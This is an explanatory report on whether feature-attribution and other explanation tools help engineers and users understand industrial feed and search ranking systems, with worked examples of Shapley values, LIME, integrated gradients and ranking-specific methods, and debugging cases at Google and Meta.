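# Explanation tools for industrial ranking systems: do they restore understanding?

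## How ranking systems work and what it would mean to understand one

A ranking system is software that chooses and orders what a person sees in a feed, a page of search results, a list of recommended products or an ad slot. Its central part is a ranking model, or ranker, which has learned from past behaviour to score each candidate item so that the system can put the items in order. No engineer writes the scoring rule, and nobody can read it off the finished model, so companies have added tools to explain the results, some for their own engineers and some for the public. To judge those tools, one needs to know something about what happens between a tap on the screen and the feed appearing, and to have some idea of what a person who understood the process would be able to do.

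### One feed request, stage by stage

A platform cannot run its best model over every item while someone waits, so it narrows the candidates in steps. ByteDance's *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes the usual sequence. A retrieval step selects thousands of candidates from a catalogue on the scale of a billion items, a model that needs little compute cuts them to hundreds, and a model that needs more compute produces the final order, all within a few hundred milliseconds.

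The social network X has released code and documentation for its "For You" feed, which makes it possible to follow a single request. According to X (2026), the system first loads the reader's recent likes, replies and other actions, along with the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts from those accounts and from strangers. Posts from accounts she follows come from a store of recent posts. To find posts from strangers, the system turns her history into an embedding, a list of learned numbers that represents her, and looks for the posts whose own embeddings match it best. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked.

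Next, a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, estimates the probability that a user will take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post, including liking it, replying, lingering on it, blocking its author and reporting it. Other platforms predict different things. YouTube ranks videos by expected watch time, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Before 2012, YouTube ranked them by clicks, and misleading thumbnails were common.

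To get from many predictions to one score, X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × probability of the action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. In August 2026 X released the weights it actually uses, and Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. Suppose a reader has a 10 percent chance of liking one post and a 0.1 percent chance of copying its link. With a weight of 1 for likes and 40 for copied links, the two actions add 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 to the post's score. A second post, with chances of 4 and 0.3 percent, gets 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16. It ranks higher, although the reader is less than half as likely to like it.

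A last set of rules then changes the order. X lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from strangers, keeps only the top of the list, and removes spam and violent material. Facebook works in a similar way. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, about 500 posts reach the scoring step, and a rule against showing several videos in a row is applied afterward. Companies can also use this stage to pursue aims that have little to do with one reader's taste. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetization.

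An item's place on the screen therefore depends on more than the ranker. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, but the variety rule depends on them. A full explanation of why a post appears third would have to cover every stage, including the one that discarded most of the competing posts.

### Why the result is hard to read

Facebook's engineers could once read their own scoring rule. In 2010 the feed ran on a formula called EdgeRank. According to Narayanan, it combined the reader's affinity for the poster, a weight for the type of item and the item's age. Engineers set the type weights by hand and programmed the affinity score. Machine learning soon replaced the formula. By 2018 a learned model supplied the probabilities, and engineers set little more than the weights in the final sum.

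The inputs have changed too. A feature is one input to the model, such as how often a user has watched a creator's videos. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical production setting as hundreds of models with thousands of features each, where some models use the outputs of others as inputs. Instagram runs more than 1,000 models, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025). Before Meta built a central register, on-call engineers had to ask a model's owners what it was for and how much it mattered, and some faults in ranking quality went unnoticed.

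By contrast, X reports that it eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", leaving the transformer to learn from the record of what people did. This shortens the list of inputs but also removes many of the inputs that had names.

Embeddings never had names. Narayanan illustrates this with the contest that Netflix opened in 2006 for a better recommendation algorithm. The most successful entries found hidden attributes that accounted for the pattern in a table of viewers and ratings. Some of these attributes amounted to genres, but the algorithm could not label them "comedy" or "action" and did not need labels to predict ratings. Models have grown since then. Meta (2026) describes an ad-ranking model with on the order of a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and embeddings that approach a terabyte.

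The model also keeps changing, partly because of its own output. Rankers train on clicks, and people can click only on what the system has shown them. Vishnampet and colleagues describe what happens when one feature is faulty. The ranker overestimates interest in an item and displays it, and people click less than predicted. The item then enters the next round of training with all its features, so the model also learns incorrect associations for the features that were working properly.

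This loop has become faster. Around 2021, an update to one of Meta's models took three to six hours to reach the machines that serve predictions. @Scale's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports a delay of about one minute with the newest method, and for some models engineers let old and new parts run side by side. The model that an explanation describes may therefore be out of service within a few hours.

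The stages themselves may not remain separate. ByteDance now runs retrieval and both ranking steps as tasks of a single transformer, and a rival design, OneRec, replaces all the stages with one model that generates recommendations directly. A tool for explaining the ranking step would have no obvious place in a system like OneRec.

### Three kinds of explanation tool

Engineers use attribution dashboards and debugging consoles. Feature attribution assigns each feature a share of the credit for a model's output, so an attribution dashboard describes the prediction stage. The system that Vishnampet and colleagues built at Meta compares each feature's importance before and during a fault, and ranks the features by how much their importance has shifted. An expert then investigates the top-ranked features, using a timeline of related events. A debugging console covers more stages, since it can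 trace one item through the whole request, showing which source supplied it, what the ranker predicted, and which rule moved or removed it.

User-facing explanations are messages in the product that give a reason for showing an item, often behind a link such as "Why am I seeing this?". Each usually covers only one stage of the ranking process. "Because you follow this account" describes how the system gathered the candidate, while "because you watched a similar video" points to an input of the prediction. Neither mentions the weights. Companies use such messages to persuade as well as to inform. Narayanan writes that Netflix and Spotify found that a stated reason makes a recommendation more persuasive, and that they altered their algorithms to be able to give one. According to Pensler (2026), in *Auf GitHub*, X also offers people who post a file that shows how ranking has affected their account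 and their posts.

A system card is a public page that describes how a ranking system works in general, rather than explaining any single decision. Its readers include curious users, journalists and regulators. Meta's card for Facebook Feed covers the stages from gathering posts to ordering them, and lists predictions with some of the signals behind each. Most of the signals are easy to understand, such as the number of videos a person skipped in a two-hour window. But one is described only as "An embedding to represent the viewer", so readers learn that the system uses an input they can't interpret, but not what information it contains. Meta warns that the models and signals change frequently. The card leaves out suggested posts and ads, so it covers only part of what appears on the screen.

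### Four abilities

"Understanding" is too vague to test a tool against, so this report defines it more precisely in terms of four abilities. An explanation tool restores understanding to the extent that it gives someone back one of these abilities.

- **Predicting** what the ranker will do. A man watches a video about sourdough to the end, expects more bread in his feed tomorrow, and finds it there.
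- **Diagnosing** its faults. A woman whose shopping page has filled with fishing rods works out that her brother ordered a present from her account.
- **Steering** it. Someone who is tired of football taps "Show less" and sees less football.
- **Accounting** for its aims and overall effects. A parent can tell a teenager that the app ranks videos by watch time, and what that does to the sleep of a whole school class.

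A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A shopper may confidently predict that she will keep seeing ads for a suitcase for a month, but have no way to stop them. Operators at ByteDance can shift their retrieval model toward a business goal by changing one setting while the system runs, without retraining the model or knowing what any number in an embedding represents.

Diagnosis can be just as narrow. In one case that Vishnampet and colleagues report, a fault in two embeddings from another model shifted the average prediction by almost 9 percent, and both embeddings appeared at the top of the list of likely causes. An engineer could trace that fault without knowing what the embeddings represented or whether the ranker normally served its users well.

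Facebook's engineers could change the feed by editing the weights in its ranking formula, but they could not say in advance what an edit would do. In the formula that Facebook introduced in 2018, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. The company realised in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the weight for reshares to 1.5. The weight for comments stayed high. Narayanan suspects that this second version rewarded divisive posts, because they draw comments, though he grants that the available documents are not enough to settle the matter.

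Researchers can measure a ranking system's overall effects without looking inside the model. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the platform X by switching the feed algorithm on for people who had been reading posts in chronological order, and off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed. Such an experiment can show how a feed affects its readers even if nobody involved could predict which post will rank first tomorrow.

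Published code also gives only a partial view. X's weights show which actions the company values, but the probabilities they multiply come from the transformer. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) cites researchers who judged an early release of the code to be of little use for understanding how the platform works. The August release also included the working weights and the filtering code, but the transformer remains as hard to interpret as before.

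### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness and plausibility are easily confused qualities of explanations, whereas the four abilities belong to people. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out this distinction for language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and recent work such as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still relies on it.

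Suppose a video app shows Ana a clip of a baker shaping a loaf, with the message "Because you like baking". The message is plausible, because Ana does bake and the reason convinces her. But it is unfaithful, because the ranker scored the clip highly for a different reason: it lasts nine seconds, and Ana finishes nearly every short clip. The clip would have ranked the same without her baking history. "Because you finish short clips" would have been faithful, though Ana might have found it odd.

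Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because they would need to know how the model works, and anyone who already knew that would not need an explanation. Human approval therefore measures plausibility. A tool might also give someone a real ability, such as knowing which answers to trust, without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would come to trust the answers with the more sensible highlights and do better at their task, although they would learn nothing about the model's reasoning from the highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is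 for a given model, task or range of inputs.

### The question and three answers

The question, then, is which of the four abilities explanation tools give back, and to whom. Three views compete.

Defenders of attribution tools hold that engineers gain working knowledge from them. They argue that even a rough attribution is useful if it leads engineers to the broken input sooner than guesswork would. A second view is that users can correct the system when a short reason shows them which of their actions it has used.

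Sceptics reply that both kinds of explanation mostly just sound right. They want companies to build readable rankers, whose scoring rules people can inspect directly, so that no separate explanation is needed. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a model its designers call interpretable must pass the same tests of faithfulness as an explanation added afterwards.

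## How feature attribution divides a ranking score among its inputs

Feature attribution methods usually divide the credit for one item's score among its inputs, and different methods can give different results for the same item. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) sorts them by the kind of access to the ranker they require. Model-agnostic methods feed inputs to the ranker and record the outputs, so they work with any ranker. Model-dependent methods use the ranker's internal structure, such as the gradients of a neural network. Most methods measure local importance, which is a feature's weight in one prediction. Engineers can sum this over many predictions to get global importance.

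The differences are easiest to see on a ranker small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a feed scores each post with this rule:

score = 2c + m + 4cm + 6r + 10p

Here c is the reader's closeness to the post's author, m is how well the topic matches her interests, r is recency and p is popularity. The interaction term 4cm adds 4 points only when a post has both closeness and topic match. Every comparison uses the same baseline input, which has all four features set to zero and scores 0.

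Post A is an old but popular post by a close friend on a topic the reader likes. It has c = m = p = 1 and r = 0, and scores 2 + 1 + 4 + 10 = 17. Post B is a new and popular post by a stranger on a topic that does not interest her. It has r = p = 1 and c = m = 0, and scores 6 + 10 = 16, so Post A ranks first.

### Removing one feature at a time

Ablation replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the score falls. Without closeness, post A loses 2 points plus the 4 interaction points, so closeness gets 6. Topic match gets 5 by the same reasoning, popularity gets 10, and recency, which is already at its baseline, gets nothing. These credits add up to 21, but the post scored 17. Ablation counts the 4 interaction points twice because removing either closeness or topic match loses them.

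Ablation can also give too little credit. If a ranker uses the larger of two nearly identical features, removing either one changes almost nothing, so neither gets credit. The method's advantage is that it needs only n + 1 runs of the ranker per item for n features.

Permutation importance is a global method similar to ablation. An engineer shuffles one feature's values among the examples in a log of past data and measures how much worse the ranker's predictions or orderings become. Each feature requires one pass over the log, usually repeated a few times because the shuffle is random. If the log contains only posts A and B, swapping their closeness values changes the scores to 11 and 18 and reverses the order. Swapping their popularity values changes nothing, because both are 1. In a longer log where popularity varies, it would probably be rated the most important feature. Shuffling can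 also create impossible examples, such as a one-minute-old post with a million views.

### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid the double counting. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint profit among the players who earned it. In a ranker, the features are the players and the score is the profit.

Each feature's share of post A's score is the average number of points it adds when the features are switched on one by one from the baseline, taken over all possible orders. Closeness adds 2 points if it comes before topic match and 6 if it comes after, because it then also completes the interaction. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so closeness's share is 4. Topic match adds either 1 or 5, which averages 3. Popularity always adds 10. The shares add up to 17, the actual score.

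In general, let v(S) be the score when only the features in a set S have their real values and the rest are at the baseline. The Shapley value of feature i is then:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S.

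| Feature | Post A, ablation | Post A, Shapley | Post B, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness (c) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Topic match (m) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Recency (r) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Popularity (p) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 21 | 17 | 16 |

Much of the method's appeal is that it is the only rule that satisfies four mathematical conditions, as shown in earlier work cited by *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024). Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score. Symmetry requires equal shares for features that contribute equally to every set of other features. The dummy condition requires a share of zero for a feature that never changes the output. Additivity requires a feature's share for the sum of two models to equal the sum of its shares for each model.

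Shapley values are additive and X's score is a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, so an engineer could calculate a feature's Shapley value for each probability, multiply it by the action's weight and add up the results. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that any method meeting the Shapley conditions must treat each output separately. Shapley values therefore cannot show how the predictions are related, for instance that posts with a high predicted chance of a like also tend to have a high predicted chance of a reply.

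The disadvantage is that an exact calculation needs the score for every subset of features, which means 16 subsets for the toy ranker but about 70 trillion for one with 46 features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. SHAP, the family of tools that estimates Shapley values, usually works from a sample of subsets. Rankers built from decision trees are an exception, because a specialised version called TreeSHAP can use the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly.

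Real features also rarely have a natural zero, so the tool must substitute a value for a missing feature. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for explaining rankings, describes three options. The tool can draw all the missing values together from the data, draw each one independently, or copy them from one fixed reference item. Drawing them independently can produce combinations that never occur in practice. The choice of method can also change each feature's share of the score.

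### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) explains one prediction by fitting a linear formula around it. It makes many altered copies of the item, runs each through the ranker, and fits the formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. It reports the formula's coefficients as the features' importance.

The coefficients depend heavily on how quickly the weights fall off as copies differ more from the original. Switching closeness, topic match and popularity on or off gives eight copies of post A. If all eight count equally, the best linear formula has coefficients of 4, 3 and 10, the same as the Shapley values. If copies close to the original get almost all the weight, the coefficients approach 6, 5 and 10, the ablation results. KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic version of SHAP, uses weights chosen to yield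 Shapley values. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models*, treat it as LIME with a different weighting. Both methods run the ranker once per altered copy, typically hundreds or thousands of times in total, and then fit a small regression.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, works only on models with usable gradients, such as neural networks. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages each feature's gradient along the way:

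IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here f is the ranker's scoring function, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For post A, the gradient for closeness is 2 + 4m, which becomes 2 + 4t along the path because m equals t there. Its average over the path is 4. The same calculation gives 3 for topic match and 10 for popularity.

These results match the Shapley values, but only because the two features enter the interaction in the same way. If the interaction were 4c²m, post A would still score 17. Shapley values would divide the 4 interaction points equally, while integrated gradients would give 2⅔ to closeness and 1⅓ to topic match. Both divisions add up to the score, so checking the total doesn't show which is better.

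In practice, the software replaces the integral with a sum over a few dozen to a few hundred steps, each requiring one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each step covers all features at once, so the number of steps does not have to grow with the number of features. The method therefore suits large neural rankers, but not decision trees, whose scores change in jumps and have a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

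### Embeddings

Unlike the toy ranker's four inputs, the individual numbers in a production ranker's embeddings have no names, so an engineer would learn little from dividing credit among them. Engineers usually treat the whole embedding as one feature instead. With ablation, Shapley values or LIME, the software replaces the whole embedding with a stand-in, such as zeros or the average over many users. With integrated gradients, the software computes a share for each number in the embedding and adds the shares together.

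A point halfway between two creators' account numbers has no meaning, so for identifiers like these, integrated gradients follows a path through the embedding space instead. Most points on that path don't correspond to any real creator.

Feature attribution shows how much an input contributed to a score, but not why. Suppose the viewer embedding listed on Facebook's system card received 40 percent of the credit for a score. An engineer would learn that the ranker relied heavily on something about the viewer, but not whether it was the viewer's taste for baking or habit of watching late at night.

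When a ranker learns from a record of actions, as X's does, an engineer could also treat each past action as a feature, delete one like from the history and score the post again. These features are readable, but there are many of them and they overlap. If the reader has liked forty baking posts, deleting any one of those likes will probably change the score very little, even if the forty together explain it.

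### A score does not explain a position

Popularity gets 10 points of credit in both posts, more than any other feature, so a dashboard would list it first for each. But it doesn't affect their order, since without it A would score 7 and B would score 6. A user who asked why A came first and was told "because it is popular" would get a reason that applies equally to B.

Adding the two explanations together makes the problem worse, because popularity's total rises to 20, compared with 6 for recency, 4 for closeness and 3 for topic match. Singh and colleagues found no principled way to combine score attributions across a list. In their experiments, the attribution for the top-ranked document alone usually did about as well as the sum of the attributions for the top five.

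The problem arises even with a simple ranker. Pliatsika and colleagues give an example in which college applicants are scored as 0.4 × grades + 0.4 × test result + 0.2 × essay. Ranking the applicants by essay alone gives the same top four, in the same order, as ranking them by the full score. The essay has the smallest weight, but it best separates those four from the rest. A feature that barely varies between candidates does little to sort them, even if its weight is large.

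Researchers have responded with methods that attribute the order of a list, or one item's place in it, to features instead of attributing the score.

### Finding a few features that reproduce the order

Singh and colleagues look for a small set of features instead of giving every feature a share. They compare orders with Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of items in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. A set's *validity* is the tau between the original order and the order the ranker produces from those features alone. Its *completeness* is the negative of the tau between the original order and the order produced without those features.

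In the toy feed, closeness alone keeps A ahead, so its validity is 1. Removing it puts B ahead, so its completeness is also 1. Popularity alone leaves the posts tied, so its validity is 0. Removing it changes nothing, so its completeness is −1, the worst possible value. Topic match alone also scores 1 on both measures, so more than one explanation can be the best.

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features out of 100, too many to check, so Singh and colleagues add one feature at a time. At each step, they choose the feature that most strengthens the correct order across a sample of document pairs, giving more weight to pairs that are far apart in the ranking. In their best-performing variants, they stop counting pairs that are already in the right order, so the next feature is chosen for how much it improves the remaining pairs.

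The tests used two public web-search benchmarks, MQ2008, with 800 queries and 46 features, and MSLR, with 10,000 queries and 136 features. For a ranker trained on pairs of documents, five features chosen in this way reached an average validity of 0.616 on MQ2008, against 0.381 for the five features with the highest SHAP values. About 81 percent of pairs were therefore in the right order, compared with 69 percent for SHAP. For one query, SHAP's five features all measured how well the words matched, and their validity was 0.27. The features chosen by the new method included PageRank, which measures how pages link to each other, and reproduced the order exactly.

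On MSLR, the best result for the corresponding ranker was 0.110, or about 56 percent of pairs, when chance would give 50. An exhaustive search found sets of just three features with a validity of about 0.3, so the step-by-step method missed much better explanations. The comparison also favours the new method, because it is designed to maximise validity and SHAP has a different purpose. The results on completeness were mixed.

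The rankers in this 2020 study relied on hand-engineered features, which X has since removed from its feed.

A separate study, *Local Point-wise Explanations of LambdaMART*, compared score-level methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, for explaining LambdaMART, a decision-tree ranker common in commercial search. It used the same two benchmarks and a third from Yahoo, with six measures that included validity and completeness. No method was consistently faithful across all measures and datasets.

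### Attributing the order of a whole list

*Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) adapts LIME so that its linear formula reproduces an order instead of a score. It uses the words of the query and documents as features. The method changes how often words occur, runs the altered texts through the ranker and fits a weight to each word. It draws the changes from patterns in the training data, so words that usually occur together tend to change together. Fitting the weights requires a smoothly varying error measure, but an order changes in jumps, so the method uses smooth approximations of standard ranking measures.

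Chowdhury and colleagues tested Rank-LIME on 50 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and text passages, using the top ten passages for each query. They rebuilt each ranking from eight weighted words and compared it with the original. Tau between the two orders was 0.61 for BM25, a word-matching formula, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for rankers built on the neural language models BERT and T5. The best competing methods reached 0.56, 0.42 and 0.41. Each Rank-LIME explanation took between 240 and 540 seconds, depending on the settings, and those for the BERT ranker still put about one pair of passages in four in the wrong order. A list of weighted words cannot show how word order changes meaning, which a neural ranker can take into account. Rankers have grown much larger since 2022, but word lists still have this limit.

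RankingSHAP keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the ranking score with the similarity between two rankings. Heuss and colleagues substitute background data for the same features in every document, rank the documents again and use Kendall's tau to measure how closely the new order matches the original. A feature's share is its average contribution to recovering the original order. Instead of tau, they can use a measure based on the order of the top few documents or the distance that one document moves.

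For posts A and B, with hidden inputs set to zero, this method gives closeness a share of 1, topic match 1, recency −1 and popularity 0. The shares add up to 1, the tau for a perfect match. Popularity no longer gets any credit, and closeness and topic match now get equal shares, although closeness is worth more points. Their shares are equal because either one is enough to put A first when recency is hidden, and A needs both when recency is present. The explanation leaves out the size of A's lead because an order shows only which post is ahead.

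Heuss and colleagues first tested RankingSHAP on a ranker they had invented for job applicants, so they knew its rules. The ranker adds up skills, experience and grades, cuts the score by 90 percent if an applicant does not meet the minimum requirements, and waives that penalty for graduates of one favoured university. In one test, every applicant met the requirements, so that feature could not affect the order. Score-level SHAP still gave it substantial credit, while RankingSHAP correctly gave it almost none. Only RankingSHAP detected a penalty against graduates of another university. The strength of these tests is that they compare attributions with a known rule, but the rule has five features and each list contains only a few applicants.

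The larger test used the MQ2008 and MSLR datasets. For the three most important features on MSLR, RankingSHAP's ranking of the features was off by 0.7 places on average, against 24.1 for score-level SHAP averaged over the top five documents. The reference ranking was a more thorough estimate of the same quantity that RankingSHAP estimates, using 65,536 samples per query. The result therefore shows that RankingSHAP estimates this quantity well with fewer samples, but not that it is the right quantity to estimate. Heuss and colleagues advise caution about the reference values and name the large amount of computation required as a limitation. At 65,536 samples, explaining the order of the roughly 500 posts that Facebook scores for one feed request would require scoring posts almost 33 million times.

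Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) argue in *RankSHAP* that existing explanations of rankings agree only weakly and sometimes contradict each other. They therefore propose conditions that any attribution for rankings should satisfy, and derive a method from them. RankSHAP divides credit for NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality that gives more weight to the top of the list. With the usual weights, swapping first and second place changes NDCG about 30 times as much as swapping ninth and tenth, if the difference in relevance is the same. Both swaps change tau, the measure RankingSHAP uses, by the same amount. A feature that mainly sorts the bottom of a feed could therefore receive a large attribution from RankingSHAP and a negligible one from RankSHAP.

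The two teams also disagree about RankingSHAP's theoretical properties. Heuss and colleagues argue that it satisfies the four Shapley conditions because it applies the ordinary Shapley formula to a new quantity. Chowdhury and colleagues say that it fails the conditions they set for rankings. The first argument is sound, but it guarantees only that the shares divide the chosen quantity consistently. The formula does not determine whether tau or NDCG describes a ranking better.

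RankSHAP's evaluation used MS MARCO, Robust04 (a collection of news articles), and a study of 30 people. Later versions of both methods appeared at research conferences, *RankingSHAP* (2025) at SIGIR and *RankSHAP* (2025) at ICLR.

### Explaining one item's place

RankingSHAP and RankSHAP alter all items at once, so neither shows what would happen if one item changed while its competitors stayed the same. Pliatsika and colleagues built ShaRP to show this. It can measure how much each feature contributes to an item's score, its rank, its presence among the top k items, or its position relative to one other item.

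To explain an item's rank, ShaRP replaces some of the item's features with values from other items, puts the altered item back into the unchanged list and records its new rank. The Shapley formula then divides the change in rank among the features. *ShaRP* uses the example of a ranking of 189 computer science departments by publications, in which Texas A&M University is 34th. The university starts at the middle of the list, 94.5, and systems research moves it up by 20.8 places, artificial intelligence by 19.5, interdisciplinary work by 18.7 and theory by 2. When the method explains the university's score instead of its rank, interdisciplinary work is the most important feature and theory has a negative effect.

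To compare two items, ShaRP uses one as the baseline for the other. With post B as the baseline and the score as the quantity being explained, post A gets 4 for closeness, 3 for topic match, −6 for recency and 0 for popularity. These add up to 1, which is A's lead over B. Unlike the tau-based attribution, this one keeps the size of each contribution, and it shows why A is above B. The contributions change with the baseline, so fully explaining A's place in a feed of 500 posts would take 499 comparisons.

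Pliatsika and colleagues check whether the shares add up to the actual rank. For Texas A&M they nearly do, giving 33.5 instead of 34. But exact Shapley values add up by definition, so this check mainly tests how accurate the estimates are. An early version of the study used tables of tennis players, universities and synthetic data, with 2 to 6 features and up to 2,000 rows. The 2025 version also covers learned rankers and reports that ShaRP helped people make sense of the department ranking. That ranking has only a handful of named features, while a production ranker may have thousands.

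## The case that attribution tools give engineers working knowledge

When a ranker's predictions suddenly go wrong, the engineer on call has to find which of several thousand features has broken, ideally before the ranker trains on the faulty data. Defenders of attribution tools argue that a rough score is good enough for this job, because it only has to put the broken feature near the top of a list short enough for a person to check.

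Meta's engineers use a toolkit called HawkEye to debug ranking and recommendation models (Meta, 2023). Each feature in these models has its own data pipeline, and several versions of a model may be running at once as experiments. Before HawkEye, engineers on call used shared notebooks that each covered a small part of the investigation, and they needed specialised knowledge and help from other teams. With HawkEye, they follow a decision tree. They first find the model whose predictions worsened when the product's results did, then the version of that model, then the features responsible, and finally the upstream data that damaged those features. Meta reports that non-experts can now work through complex faults with little help.

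The reported time savings are large but vague. In 2023, Meta reported "order of magnitude improvements" in debugging time over two years. The following July, Meta (2024) reported a 50 percent cut in the time needed to find the cause of prediction faults. Neither account includes hours or incident counts, so it is unclear whether the two figures measure the same thing.

### An incident at Google in October 2019

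*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes a fault detected through an attribution score. In October 2019 a monitoring service alerted Claudiu Gruia, a Google engineer who worked on models that recommend content to billions of users a day. The importance of one feature, F1, had suddenly dropped, and the model's accuracy had fallen sharply too. Gruia quickly retrained the model. Two other features, F4 and F6, became more important and made up for the loss of F1, and accuracy recovered. Further investigation then showed that an infrastructure migration had left F1, which a separate team produced, missing from many examples.

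Missing data lowers a feature's average importance even when the model itself has not changed. Suppose F1 shifts the prediction by 0.10 on average when it is present and is assigned no importance when it is missing. If the share of examples that contain F1 falls from 90 to 30 percent, its average importance falls from 0.09 to 0.03.

Gruia repaired the model before anyone knew what had gone wrong. The alert identified F1 as the feature that had stopped contributing, which was enough to justify retraining. The repair worked because F4 and F6 could replace F1.

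If Google monitored accuracy alone, it could wait days, weeks or months for the true outcomes needed to measure it. For example, a person may buy a product long after seeing the ad. Feature values are available at once, but engineers can't tell from a change in those values how much it affects the predictions, and they have no common scale for comparing a change in a number with a change in an embedding. Attributions are all in the units of the prediction, so engineers can track an embedding like any other feature.

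Taly and Sato concede that the method produces false alarms and misses some faults, including an artificial case in which a feature with zero attribution ruins a model's accuracy. They advise engineers to monitor the features' values as well. Their article also promotes a monitoring service that Google sells to cloud customers, and describes one success without reporting how many alerts were false.

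### How Meta traces an anomaly to a feature

Meta has published a fuller test. Vishnampet and colleagues' system starts from calibration, the number of events a model predicted divided by the number that occurred. If an ads model predicts 1,090 clicks and people click 1,000 times, its calibration is 1.09. A large departure from 1 triggers an investigation.

The software takes one sample of inputs from the period of the anomaly and another from the same hour on the previous day. An earlier design used the previous hour, but this added noise because many features follow a daily rhythm. Both samples run on separate hardware through the same older version of the model, which has trained on neither. Any difference in their results should therefore come from the inputs, not from a damaged model or a faulty server.

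Next, the software ablates each feature in each example. If p is the original prediction and p̃ is the prediction with the feature at its baseline, the feature's local importance is:

w = log(p̃ / p) if p is above a fixed threshold

w = log((1 − p̃) / (1 − p)) otherwise

The threshold replaces the true outcome, which can take hours to reach the training data. The two formulas are modelled on the training loss function, which penalises an error lightly when the prediction is already close to the right answer. If the threshold is 0.1 and removing a feature halves the prediction, a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 gives w = log(0.5), or about −0.69. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 gives log(0.99 / 0.98), or about 0.01. A simpler score, 1 − p̃/p, would be 0.5 in both cases.

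The baseline is a fixed value for a numeric feature, "unknown" for a categorical feature and a list of zeros for an embedding. Training already uses these values whenever a feature is missing. They stay the same from day to day because a baseline that changed with the data could make a working feature look faulty.

The software then combines the local scores into a global one:

global importance = coverage × median of |w| where w is not zero

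Coverage is the share of examples in which w is not zero. If a feature affects 4,000 of 10,000 examples and its median score there is 0.05, its global importance is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If a broken pipeline leaves the feature in only 1,000 examples, its importance falls to 0.005. An ordinary median over all 10,000 examples would be zero in both cases and would hide the fault. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling out, but it can hide a fault that only reverses a feature's effect. Vishnampet and colleagues consider such faults uncommon.

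Finally, the software ranks the features by how much their global importance changed between the two samples, and an expert checks the top of the list.

The calculation uses 10,000 examples from each period, which the team chose by resampling the data until the estimates were steady enough. With about 1,000 features, that makes 1,000 × 10,000 × 2, or roughly 20 million runs of the model. The team compared this method with one that needs much less computation, which measures how strongly each feature correlates with the predictions and looks for changes. The correlation method needs only data that Meta has already logged.

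### Eleven faults

Vishnampet and colleagues tested both methods on 11 faults. They simulated ten on the same data and based the other on a real fault. They counted a corrupted feature as found if a method ranked it among its top 30.

| Fault | Cases | Features corrupted | Found by ablation | Found by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong values in one feature | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Three or four features missing, in all or half of the examples | 4 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
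| Items or weights missing from a list | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two embeddings corrupted | 1 | 2 | 2 | not scored |
| Total | 11 | 22 | 15 | 7 of 20 |

Ablation found 68 percent of the corrupted features overall. Correlation has no score for the embedding case, but on the ten cases they share, ablation found 65 percent and correlation found 35 percent. Ablation found at least one corrupted feature in every case, while correlation did so in five of its ten. Finding even one is useful because several features often fail for the same reason, so one of them can lead an engineer to the cause. A random list of 30 out of 1,000 features would include any particular feature 3 percent of the time.

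In one case, three randomly chosen features were missing from half of the examples, and correlation found all three while ablation found one. Ablation tended to miss features that had mattered little before the fault. Such misses may be tolerable, because completely removing a feature from the less important half of the features changed the predictions by 0.12 percent on average and 1 percent at most.

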